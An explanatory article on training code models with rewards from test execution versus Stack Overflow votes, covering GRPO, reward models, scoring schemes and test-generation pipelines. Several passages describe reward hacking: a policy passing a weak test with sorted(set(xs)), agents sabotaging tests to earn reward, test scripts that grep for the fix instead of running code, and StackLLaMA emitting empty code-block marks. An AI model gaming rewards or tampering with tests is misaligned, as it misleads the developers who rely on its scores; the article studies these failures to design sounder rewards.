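# Execution feedback and community votes as reward signals for code models

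## What does it mean to reward a code model with tests or with votes?

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Developers improve these models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. For code, the score can come from running the program. Compiler errors, crashes and test results, together called execution feedback, are evidence of whether the program meets the task's requirements. The score can also come from people. Programmers have voted on each other's answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, since 2008, and these votes form a large public record of their judgements.

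Tests and votes measure different things. Passing tests is the usual stand-in for functional correctness, meaning that the code does what the task asks. A vote records that somebody liked an answer. People like answers that work, but also ones that are short, well explained, fast or familiar. Some of those reasons concern non-functional quality, which covers properties of working code other than its results, such as readability, idiom, speed and security.

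### How a score changes a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text and code. A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example in which the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base completes a half-sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model produces the right name, then continues with senators, a gambling law and calendar trivia. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but narrows the data to questions with good answers, which the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.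 This requires only a way to score answers, which for code is often much easier than writing a perfect one.

That number is the reward. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and they call each complete attempt at a task a rollout. Lambert illustrates the loop with a thermostat that gets 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. After many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, though nobody programmed that rule. A language model usually gets a single reward for its whole answer, so a forty-line program with one bad line gets one number that doesn't show which line is wrong.

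The update depends only on the reward, so it reinforces whatever raised the reward, whether or not the designer intended it. Lambert describes the reward in training on human preferences as a proxy at best. The standard precaution is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model. This slows the drift but does not fix a bad reward.

### From comparisons to scores

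A test produces a number directly, but human preferences usually have to be converted into one, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one. The data therefore usually consists of preference pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that produces one number instead of text.

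The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose answer a scores 2.0 and answer b scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that people would choose a over b 82% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the recorded choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.20 if people chose a and 1.70 if they chose b. If they chose b, the update pushes the two scores towards each other.

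A reward model trained on votes predicts which of two answers people will prefer from the difference between their scores. As the reward-modelling chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. Any two scores 1.5 apart, such as 12.0 and 10.5, give the higher-scoring answer an 82% chance of being preferred. For code, this means that no score marks the point where programs start to work, and an answer can comfortably beat a worse one even when neither runs.

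### Learning from a group of attempts

Once each rollout has a reward, an algorithm uses the rewards to update the policy. A common choice is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains an additional network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO removes that network and compares the policy's attempts with one another instead.

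For each prompt the policy writes several answers; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Each answer receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread:

advantage of answer i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage, so the correct lines of a failing program lose probability along with the faulty one. The algorithm also caps the credit a single update can get for changing a token's probability, and it includes the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

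If a model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and two pass the tests and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing program an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. When fewer attempts pass, each passing program gets a larger advantage, so training pushes the model more strongly towards it.

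Rewards of 1 or 0 are common in this kind of training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, gives an answer 1 if an automatic checker finds it equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on outcomes that a program can check. A pass/fail test works in much the same way. When every attempt in a group passes, or every attempt fails, the rewards have no spread. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, describes. All the advantages are then zero, so the policy gets no signal from that prompt apart from the drift penalty.

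GRPO can use rewards from sources other than tests. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward came from a reward model. The same algorithm can therefore optimise for either tests or votes, and the two approaches differ only in where the reward comes from.

### What a Stack Overflow vote records

On Stack Overflow, users answer each other's questions, and readers vote each answer up or down. Nobody checks whether a voter ran the code. The site displays an answer's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as its score.

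For most of Stack Overflow's history, a user needed 15 reputation points to vote up and 125 to vote down, and users earn reputation mainly when others approve of their posts. In autumn 2025 the company introduced "free votes" for newer users below those thresholds (Stack Overflow, 2025). It did so because, according to its *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025), the barriers had once been a practical defence against spam and bad actors but now kept newcomers from taking part. Recent votes therefore come from a wider and probably less experienced group than older ones, and a dataset that pools all years mixes votes from both groups.

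The person who asked the question can also mark one answer at a time as accepted. The rules on Meta Stack Exchange, the discussion site for Stack Overflow's network, let askers change or withdraw their choice at any time and advise them to pick the answer that was most helpful "to you, personally". Commenters there dispute that advice, and one argues that askers should accept the answer that is most helpful in general. Accepting an answer is optional. In an early blog post, Stack Overflow (2008) compared it to an informal thank-you and warned that the community might disagree with the choice.

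Voters sometimes prefer another answer to the accepted one by a wide margin. Stack Overflow awards its Populist badge for the highest-scoring answer to a question when it has more than double the score of an accepted answer that scored above 10. According to Stack Overflow (2026), 21 users earned it in February 2026. Some of these answers offer another approach, and others replace an outdated solution. Acceptance reflects one person's judgment at one moment, while net votes accumulate for as long as people read the page.

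Since 19 February 2026, all users of the site have been able to post open-ended questions that invite opinions and experience. Votes on answers to these questions may have nothing to do with whether any code works.

### One question, four answers

A small example will serve for the comparison. A programmer has a Python list called `xs` and wants to remove the duplicates while keeping the remaining items in their original order. Here are four answers:

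```python
# Set
result = list(set(xs))

# Dict
result = list(dict.fromkeys(xs))

# Loop
result = []
for x in xs:
    if x not in result:
        result.append(x)

# OrderedDict
from collections import OrderedDict
result = list(OrderedDict.fromkeys(xs))
```

The set answer removes duplicates but can lose the order, because Python does not guarantee the order of a set. The dict answer builds a dictionary whose keys are the items, and a dictionary holds each key only once. This is short and correct in current Python, but it was not always safe. According to *Can I rely on dict insertion order*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, dictionaries in the standard interpreter kept their order in version 3.6 only as a side effect of how they stored data, and the language guaranteed it from version 3.7. Before then, the careful choice was `OrderedDict`, a dictionary designed to keep its order. The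 `OrderedDict` answer still works but is now longer than necessary. The loop is correct in every version.

A unit test is a small program that runs code on a chosen input and checks the result. A suitable input is `[2, 4, 5, 3, 4, 5, 2, 1]`, which should become `[2, 4, 5, 3, 1]`. It comes from a question on a Python mailing list, to which Wichmann (2020) replied with the dict answer in *Possible usage of dict comprehensions*. The set answer fails because it returns `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` in the standard interpreter, while the other three answers pass. The table adds the GRPO advantages for a group of these four answers, along with invented vote counts for a thread that has been online for many years.

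| Answer | Test reward | GRPO advantage | Net votes (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 0 | −1.73 | 35 |
| Dict | 1 | +0.58 | 420 |
| Loop | 1 | +0.58 | 90 |
| OrderedDict | 1 | +0.58 | 850 |

The test separates the set answer from the other three, so it settles only three of the six possible pairs. If the policy stopped producing the set answer, every reward would be 1, every advantage would be 0, and the policy would learn nothing more from this test. Yet the three passing answers are not equally good. The loop searches the whole result list for each new item, so its running time can grow with the square of the list's length, as W3Docs' *How do I remove duplicates from a list while preserving order* notes, whereas the dict answer's time grows in proportion to the length. A time limit would expose that difference. A test on a list of lists would favor the loop instead, since Python does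 not accept a list as a dictionary key and only the loop would pass. Tests can capture such differences, but only if someone writes them to do so.

The votes order all six pairs. In this thread they agree with the test on the three pairs it settles, which is some evidence that voters noticed the lost order. The votes on the other three pairs reflect mixed reasons. Readers may prefer the dict answer to the loop because it is faster and more idiomatic, and a developer might well want a policy to learn that preference. The OrderedDict answer leads mostly because it was the right advice for years and gathered votes throughout. The votes record only that it won, so a reward model trained on them will score the older idiom above the better one unless whoever prepares the data corrects for age.

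One of three questions about either signal is whether it tracks working code. The test above does so only because of its input. W3Docs demonstrates its loop on the list `[1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6]`, where the set answer passes by accident because small integers tend to come out of a set in ascending order and the correct result is also in ascending order.

Tests and votes also differ in when they are available. A test needs someone to work out the expected result and a machine set up to run the code. Votes exist only for answers that people posted in public, so a reward model has to predict what votes a program newly written by the policy would have received.

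The last question is whether the reward still measures what it was meant to once a policy is trained on it. During training, a policy produces thousands of answers and keeps whatever scores well, so it is far more likely than ordinary use to exploit flaws in the reward. With W3Docs' list as the only test, a policy could learn to write `sorted(set(xs))`, which sorts the items instead of preserving their original order but earns full reward every time. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. With a reward model built from votes, the equivalent would be code that resembles popular answers, whether or not it runs.

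## How is running code turned into a training reward?

The policy's answer usually mixes code with explanation, so a scoring program has to extract the code, run it against tests and convert the results into a single number, the reward. How it converts them matters because training can't favor one program over another if both receive the same reward.

### From an answer to a number

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, describes a typical method. The model is told to put its Python in a marked code block, and the scoring program runs only the last such block in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine. Some problems have unit tests that call a named function and check what it returns. Others have pairs of input and output text, and the code must print the right output for each input. The reward is 1 if every test passes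 and 0 otherwise.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the core of the method in a listing of about twenty lines. The code writes the candidate program and its tests to two files in a temporary directory, then starts a test runner with a three-second time limit. It returns 1 if the runner reports success and 0 otherwise, including when time runs out. According to a comment in the listing, a production system needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits and blocked network access.

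Small details in how tests are chosen and run can spoil the reward. In *RLTF*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that a generated program with a memory fault could freeze the process scoring it, so they gave each test run its own process. *Rufus-Air* uses at most 50 tests per problem and picks them by a fixed rule, so that all attempts at a problem are scored on the same tests. Otherwise, an attempt scored on easier tests would look better than the rest of its group.

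Isolation is harder when the model works as an agent, issuing commands over many turns to fix a bug in an existing project. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, runs the agent in a container with no network. It still recommends filtering the agent's commands, because an agent with unrestricted use of the command line will try dangerous commands and could earn the reward by sabotaging the tests. *LEGO-RL* (2026) starts a fresh sandbox for every attempt and hides the project's version history, restoring it only if the tests need it.

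### Four ways to score the same run

Suppose the scoring program runs the four duplicate-removing answers on three tests. The first is the list `[2, 4, 5, 3, 4, 5, 2, 1]`, on which the set answer loses the order. The second is the W3Docs list, on which the set answer passes by accident. The third is a list of lists, `[[1], [2], [1]]`, which should become `[[1], [2]]`. The loop handles it, but the other three answers crash.

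The crudest reward checks only whether the code compiles, which for Python means that the interpreter can parse it. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this reward when a problem has no tests, giving +1 for code that compiles and −1 for code that does not. A graded reward distinguishes kinds of failure. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives −1 for a compile error, −0.6 for a crash, −0.3 for a failed test and +1 for passing every test. Another reward is the fraction of tests passed, and the strictest gives credit only when the code passes them all. The table counts a crash on any test as a crash.

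| Answer | Tests passed | Compiles | Graded | Fraction passed | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 1 of 3 | +1 | −0.6 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Dict | 2 of 3 | +1 | −0.6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Loop | 3 of 3 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| OrderedDict | 2 of 3 | +1 | −0.6 | 0.67 | 0 |

All four answers compile, so a compile-only reward gives them the same score and GRPO has no difference to learn from. The line `result = xs`, which removes no duplicates, would also earn +1. Such a reward can teach a policy to avoid errors like unclosed brackets, but nothing more once its code compiles. Even when the reward includes tests, training tends to fix shallow errors first. When Liu and colleagues compared a model's programs before and after training, fewer crashed or failed to compile and more passed, but the share that ran and then failed a test also rose. Many programs had gone from crashing to giving a wrong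 answer.

The exact size of a penalty often makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. In the table, the graded and all-or-nothing columns each contain only two values, and both give the loop an advantage of +1.73 and the other answers −0.58. The dict answer, which works for most lists, therefore gets the same negative advantage as the set answer. The fraction passed separates them, giving +1.41 to the loop, 0 to the two dictionary answers and −1.41 to the set. The third test may not be fair, since the question never said what the list might contain. Without that test, all three test-based rewards would produce the same advantages as the single test did earlier.

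Graded penalties make a difference when no program in a group passes. For example, a group with one syntax error, two crashes and one wrong output might score −1, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.3. The program with the wrong output then gets an advantage of about +1.31, so training makes it more likely even though it is wrong. This helps a model that still struggles to write code that runs, but is not much use to one whose code usually runs. *Rufus-Air* left out a comparable penalty for badly formatted answers because 98–100% of answers already had the right format before this stage of training.

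Some designs combine the scales. In *MAS-OPD* (2026), a paper on training several models to work as a team, the model that writes code earns 0.10 if its program builds, 0.10 if the program runs on a small sample of the tests without crashing or timing out, and up to 0.80 for the fraction of all tests passed. A program that meets the first two conditions but fails every test still earns 0.20.

### When every attempt fails

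An all-or-nothing reward is sparse on hard problems because successes are rare, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these cases zero-variance prompts. If a policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, every attempt will fail in about 85% of groups of 16 and about 53% of groups of 64.

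One response is to choose the problems carefully. *Rufus-Air* dropped any problem that a strong outside model never solved, since it might be impossible or have broken tests. It also dropped problems that the policy solved in all four trial attempts. It kept those the policy failed all four times, in the hope that one of the 64 attempts per problem during training would succeed. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, the share solved in one attempt rose from 68.6% to 75.9%, while the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose only from 85.1% to 87.4%. So most of the gain was in reliability on problems the model could already sometimes solve, which is expected because the reward can only reinforce successes that occur.

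A more direct attempt at a remedy is partial credit, which gives a program that passes seven tests out of ten a higher reward than one that passes two. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on the same problems with the same settings, changing only the reward, and repeated the comparison on one model with a second algorithm. Partial credit sped up early learning in their main GRPO run but did not lead to better models. One 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO solved 40.9% of held-out problems in one attempt with partial credit and 40.6% with all-or-nothing reward. Given 16 attempts, it solved 55.6% with partial credit and 57.6% without. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 44.2% in one attempt with partial credit and 46.4% without. Giving harder tests more weight did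 not help, and neither did starting with partial credit and switching later.

Li and colleagues argue that the cause was that the fraction of tests passed is a poor measure of progress. A brute-force program can pass most tests and be nowhere near a full solution, while a nearly correct one with a small bug may score badly. The set answer, for example, earns a third of the reward for its accidental pass on the W3Docs list, but that doesn't mean it is a third of the way to preserving the order of a list. When no attempt passes every test, the updates from partly successful programs point in different directions and tend to cancel out. A shortage of intermediate scores was not the cause, since 77.5% of the groups whose rewards differed at all contained at least three different values.

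*Beyond Binary* (2026) found something similar in a setting where the model revises its code over several turns. Rewarding only the raw fraction of tests passed did worse than GRPO with a reward only for the final outcome, especially on harder benchmarks. Adding the final-outcome reward to the fraction improved results, and weighting the tests more carefully improved them further. Partial credit can therefore help, but it seems to need to be combined with a reward for full success. Consistent with this, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, recommend keeping execution as the main reward for writing code from a description and using other signals only to supplement it where it is sparse.

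Reward rules still vary, and some produce odd results. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes all its tests, and otherwise the fraction of the first ten tests that it passes. A program that passes the first ten tests but fails the eleventh therefore also earns 1.

### Giving credit to the right part

GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same credit, which the earliest of these systems already tried to avoid. CodeRL, from the software company Salesforce, added a second network, called a critic, that read a problem and a program and learned to predict which of the four outcomes (compile error, crash, failed test or pass) the program would get. The critic could make this prediction at every token, and during training each token's share of the reward depended on how strongly the critic predicted the true outcome at that point. Le and colleagues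 also subtracted the score of the model's most likely program from each program's score, so an imperfect program could earn a positive reward by beating it.

On APPS, a collection of programming problems, a model with 770 million parameters initially solved 2.00% of problems in one attempt. Training with the critic raised this to 2.20%, while giving every token the same reward lowered it to 1.62%. These success rates are very low and come from a small model. *Rufus-Air* later gained 7.3 points with one reward for the whole answer, so a model that succeeds more often may need a critic less.

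RLTF, from Tencent, used the error message to locate the fault. If a program crashed because of a bad index or an undefined name, the penalty fell on the line that caused the crash. For timeouts and runaway recursion, it fell on the whole program, because no single line caused the failure. RLTF also added partial credit, calculated as −0.3 + 1.3 × (fraction of tests passed), so the set answer, with one pass in three, would earn about 0.13. Together, these refinements raised the same kind of 770-million-parameter model from 1.37% to 1.45% on APPS. A larger model went from 1.64% to 2.04% with the full method.

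A program that runs but prints the wrong answer produces no error message, so no penalty scheme based on error messages can locate the faulty line. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing each function separately. A strong code model first rewrites a known correct solution as several functions, then writes unit tests for each one. The pipeline keeps a test only if the correct function passes it and the result depends on what the function returns. The model in training receives the rewritten solution with the function bodies removed and fills them in, eight times per problem. To label a function the model wrote, the pipeline replaces only that function in the correct program and runs its tests.

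The training method is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) rather than GRPO, and it learns from a fixed set of answers labelled good or bad. The new version adds a second term to the training objective, so that a failing program can lose probability as a whole while its correct functions gain some back. It also covers programs that pass the original tests despite containing a function that fails its own tests. When Nechnech and colleagues removed the labels that differed from the overall result, most of the improvement disappeared.

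The labels look accurate. The researchers took failing programs and replaced the functions labelled faulty with correct versions, which repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled correct repaired 1.2%. Labels from a language model that judged the functions without running them were much worse, and matched the test results for only 52.2% of the functions that passed.

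The gains in finished models are small. On the hard version of BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model went from 11.5% with ordinary KTO to 12.8%. The paper reports this as a relative improvement of 11.3%, but the benchmark has 148 tasks, so the model solved two more. On LiveCodeBench, the same model went from 11.6% to 12.7%. Scores rose on both benchmarks across three repeated runs and for two other models, so the effect is probably real. The method also needs problems that divide naturally into functions, which rules out one-line answers like `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`.

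Finer credit has also helped agents, whose attempts are far longer. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), GRPO with a reward for correctness alone raised the share of real software bugs fixed from 35.2% to 39.6%. Adding a reward for the agent's own checks, together with token-level credit, raised it to 43.0%. Shuffling the token-level credit while keeping its total the same lowered the result to 40.0%, which suggests that where the credit goes matters. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), further training from the same starting point reached 53.0% accuracy with scores for individual steps and 48.0% without them.

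### Writing the missing tests

This approach requires tests, which most code on the internet lacks. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write them. GPT-4o-mini took about 124,000 Python problems from existing datasets, rewrote each as a clear exercise, and wrote around 20 tests for it. Many of these tests were wrong, so a stronger code model wrote a solution to each problem, and the pipeline deleted every test that this solution failed. It then dropped problems with fewer than five tests left, leaving about 87,000 problems and 1.38 million tests. Where the stronger model misunderstands a problem, the surviving tests match its mistaken solution.

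The tests could serve directly as a reward, but AceCoder also used them to train a reward model. For each problem, a model wrote 16 programs, and the pipeline turned their pass rates into preference pairs. In each pair, the better program had to pass more than 80% of the tests and lead the other by more than 40 percentage points. The worse program had to pass at least one test, because a score of zero often came from a trivial slip or a missing package. In the running example, only one of the six possible pairs meets this rule, with the loop over the set as the better program. The loop also passes more tests than the dict answer, but its lead of 33 points is too small.

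About 300,000 such pairs were used to train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, as is done with human preference pairs. To test it, Zeng and colleagues had other models write up to 64 programs per problem and kept the one the reward model scored highest. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over several benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 49.3%. Always choosing the best of the same 64 programs would have given 72.3%, so the reward model achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. A stronger code model rose from 55.2% to 57.8%. In a separate comparison with 16 programs per problem, filtering the tests added 1.0 to 2.5 points.

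The two rewards then competed in reinforcement learning, one using the reward model's score and the other an all-or-nothing test result:

| Starting model | Before | Reward model | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

Running the tests gave better results than using a reward model in two of three cases, but the advantage was clear only for the base model, which had not been fine-tuned. For that model, the reward model made results worse on some benchmarks, and Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a learned reward and one obtained by running code. Because both rewards came from the same tests, it measures what is lost by predicting test results instead of running the tests, and it does not compare tests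 with human votes.

### Taking tests from real fixes

Single-function exercises cover only a small part of programming. Tests for work on whole projects usually come from GitHub, where developers propose changes as pull requests. A pull request that fixes a reported bug often contains a description of the problem, a correct fix and tests that check the fix, which is everything a training task needs.

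SWE-Universe, a system from Alibaba's Qwen team, automatically converts merged code changes into tasks. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system was built, and *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes its use for rewards. A language model splits each merged change into a fix patch, which repairs the code, and a test patch, which adds or changes tests. The system then restores the project to its state before the fix, and an agent installs the project's dependencies and writes a script that runs the tests. The script must fail when the project has the new tests but not the fix, and pass when it has both. If either condition isn't met, the agent tries again, for up to 100 turns. During training, the policy receives the bug report and the broken project, and the script's result is its all-or-nothing reward.

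The check before the fix excludes tests that would pass anyway. In the running example, a suite containing only the W3Docs list could not test a fix to the set answer, because the broken version already passes. A script could also fail before the fix and pass after it without running the code, by searching the source files for the text of the fix. SWE-Universe therefore has a language model inspect each script and reject such shortcuts. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scripts, 85.0% of them distinguished the broken project from the fixed one, but only 77.8% did so by running the code.

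Chen and colleagues obtained 807,693 tasks in many programming languages from about 33 million pull requests. Before reinforcement learning, they removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the starting model. After reinforcement learning, a 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from about 32% to 42.0% on a multilingual benchmark of real bugs. They also applied the method to Qwen's flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reached 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in Python projects. Without a score for the same model before this training, it is hard to say how much of that result came from the tests.

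Defective tasks can also make rewards sparse. The Qwen Team found that tasks no attempt had solved were much more likely to have unclear descriptions or tests that checked something other than what the description asked for. More attempts or partial credit would not fix those tasks. Fail-then-pass checking cannot catch the defect because it checks the tests against the fix, not against the description.

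The same check can train a model to write tests. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a model proposes eight sets of tests for each bug report. Its reward depends on whether the tests fail on the original code and pass on the true fix, and on how well they separate good candidate repairs from bad ones.

A fix also has to leave the rest of the project working, so repository tasks often include tests that passed before the change and should still pass after it. If the reward were just the fraction of tests passed, a policy could break an old feature and make up for it by passing more of the new tests. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) prevents this by giving partial credit for the requested behaviour but setting the whole reward to zero if any old test fails.

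## How are community votes turned into a training reward?

Developers train a reward model on answers that people have already voted on, then use it to score a policy's new answers. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) laid much of the groundwork in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wanted a model to learn people's preferences from a small number of hand-labelled comparisons, so they first trained it on millions of comparisons that already existed online. These included 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. The rest were pairs of Reddit comments and pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after someone removed vandalism.

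With the extra stage, models with more than about a billion parameters learned new tasks better from only 500 labelled pairs. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 pairs. The new tasks were judging summaries, picking sensible endings to descriptions of events, and answering questions about ethics. None of them involved code, so the result suggests only that models learn something general about what people like from forum votes.

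Training on the comparisons alone transferred badly, and often did worse than skipping the stage. For good transfer, the model also needed training in next-token prediction on the better answer in each pair. Askell and colleagues suspect that comparisons alone teach shallow cues, such as length or word frequency. Discarding part of the ranking also helped. Accuracy on the new tasks rose by about 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000 when the model learned to label the better answer "good" and the worse one "bad", instead of learning that one beat the other. They think this is because a model that has learned one forum's exact ranking has to unlearn parts of it when another task ranks things differently.

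### From a vote count to a score

Somebody has to decide when one answer counts as better than another. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, give each answer a score that depends on its net votes, v:

- If v is negative, the score is −1.
- Otherwise, the score is log₂(1 + v), rounded up, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer.

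An answer with 40 votes scores 6, because log₂(41) is about 5.36. An accepted answer with 7 votes scores 3 + 1 = 4, and an answer with −2 votes scores −1.

The formula comes from Askell and colleagues, who round to the nearest whole number, so 40 votes score 5. The other two examples score the same either way. Rounding matters because Askell and colleagues built pairs only from answers with different scores. With their rounding, every count from 22 to 44 scores 5, so an answer with 44 votes is never preferred to one with 22. Rounding up gives those two answers 6 and 5. In both versions, an answer with 1 vote scores 1 and is preferred to an answer with 0 votes, which scores 0.

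Taking a logarithm doesn't change which of two counts is larger, so the formula differs from a plain comparison of net votes in only three ways: it ignores small leads, it treats all negative totals alike, and it lets acceptance make up for missing votes. Acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the votes. The table applies the formula to the four duplicate-removing answers, with none accepted.

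| Answer | Net votes (invented) | Score, rounded up | Score, rounded to nearest | Score from rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 35 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Loop | 90 | 7 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Dict | 420 | 9 | 9 | 0.67 |
| OrderedDict | 850 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

If the asker accepted the dict answer, its score would rise to 10 and tie with the OrderedDict answer. Under Askell and colleagues' rule, the pair that favours the older idiom would then drop out of the training data. If the asker accepted the set answer, which loses the order, rounding up would give it the same score as the loop answer, which works.

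The last column discards the vote counts and keeps only the order of the answers. *Can Machines Read Coding Manuals Yet?* (Abdelaziz, Dolby and colleagues, 2021) ranked the answers to each question by votes, kept one answer from each tie, and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The table assumes equal steps between ranks. Four answers with 1, 2, 3 and 4 votes would get the same scores as the four in the table.

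The Bradley-Terry formula ignores the size of a lead too. It treats 850 votes against 35 as the same kind of evidence as 850 against 420. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, made the size count by requiring a minimum gap between the reward model's two scores:

required gap = log₁₀(votes for the better answer / votes for the worse answer)

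Training penalises the reward model only when the gap between its scores for two answers is smaller than this margin. The model must score the OrderedDict answer at least 0.31 above the dict answer and 1.39 above the set answer to avoid a penalty. Rosset and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one of its answers had 30% more votes than another. A percentage rule filters out little when votes are scarce, since an answer with 4 votes against another's 3 is enough to pass.

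A reward model can only partly predict the order of votes from the text. Abdelaziz and colleagues gave models a question with its answers and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the model always puts the top-voted answer first, 0.5 if it always puts it second, and so on. Their questions had about five answers each, and a random order of five answers would average 0.46. A model already trained on a lot of Stack Overflow text scored 0.59, and training it on vote ranks raised that to 0.67. These models were small, and larger ones would presumably do better. But one would expect some shortfall if votes also depend on things that are not in the answer.

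### What else moves a vote count

Vote counts depend partly on traffic. A mediocre answer might collect 40 votes from a million page views, while an excellent answer to an obscure question collects 7 votes from 2,000. A reward model trained on raw vote counts across all questions would rate the mediocre answer higher, although a far smaller share of its readers voted for it. Comparing answers only with others to the same question removes most of this effect, because they appear on the same page.

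Comparing answers within one question does not remove the head start that older answers have, and position on the page adds to it. Stack Overflow normally lists the highest-scoring answers first, so an early lead brings more readers, who bring more votes. Rosset and colleagues cite research from 2016 on both position bias and this rich-get-richer pattern, though they also cite evidence that votes generally agree with usefulness. Reputation may also distort votes. The author's name and reputation appear beside each answer, and if readers favour well-known authors, comparing answers within one question does not remove that advantage, because the answers have different authors.

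The effect of timing on votes can be partly removed. Stanford Human Preferences is a dataset of 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments. According to its description on DagsHub, a comment counts as better only if it has the higher score despite having appeared later. A higher score for the earlier comment does not count as a preference, because that comment might have had more readers.

If the four duplicate-removing answers appeared in the order set, loop, OrderedDict, dict, this rule would keep five of the six pairs and drop the one in which the OrderedDict answer beats the dict answer, which teaches an outdated idiom. But the rule can't correct that pair's label. And because the newer answer wins every remaining pair, a reward model could do fairly well just by recognising newer-looking code.

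### StackLLaMA

The first widely known attempt to use Stack Exchange votes in reinforcement learning came in April 2023 from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. *StackLLaMA* (Beeching, Belkada and colleagues, 2023) started from a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Current models are far more capable, but *StackLLaMA* describes every step, including what went wrong.

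They first fine-tuned the model on questions and answers from Stack Exchange. Then they scored the answers with Askell and colleagues' formula and sampled at most ten pairs per question, so that questions with dozens of answers would not dominate the data. They trained the reward model on 100,000 of these pairs with the Bradley-Terry method and checked it on another 50,000, according to Hugging Face's software guide, *Using LLaMA models with TRL*. Finally, they trained the policy on the reward model's scores with proximal policy optimisation and the usual drift penalty.

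In some runs, Beeching and colleagues saw the reward rise suddenly while the policy produced mostly repetitions of the mark that opens and closes a block of code. Answers with code blocks tend to rank higher on Stack Exchange, so the reward model had learned to favor them, and the policy had learned to produce the marks without any code inside. Beeching and colleagues saw this fairly rarely and expected the drift penalty to counteract it. Still, it clearly illustrates the shallow cues that Askell and colleagues had worried about, and a single unit test would have given such an answer a reward of 0.

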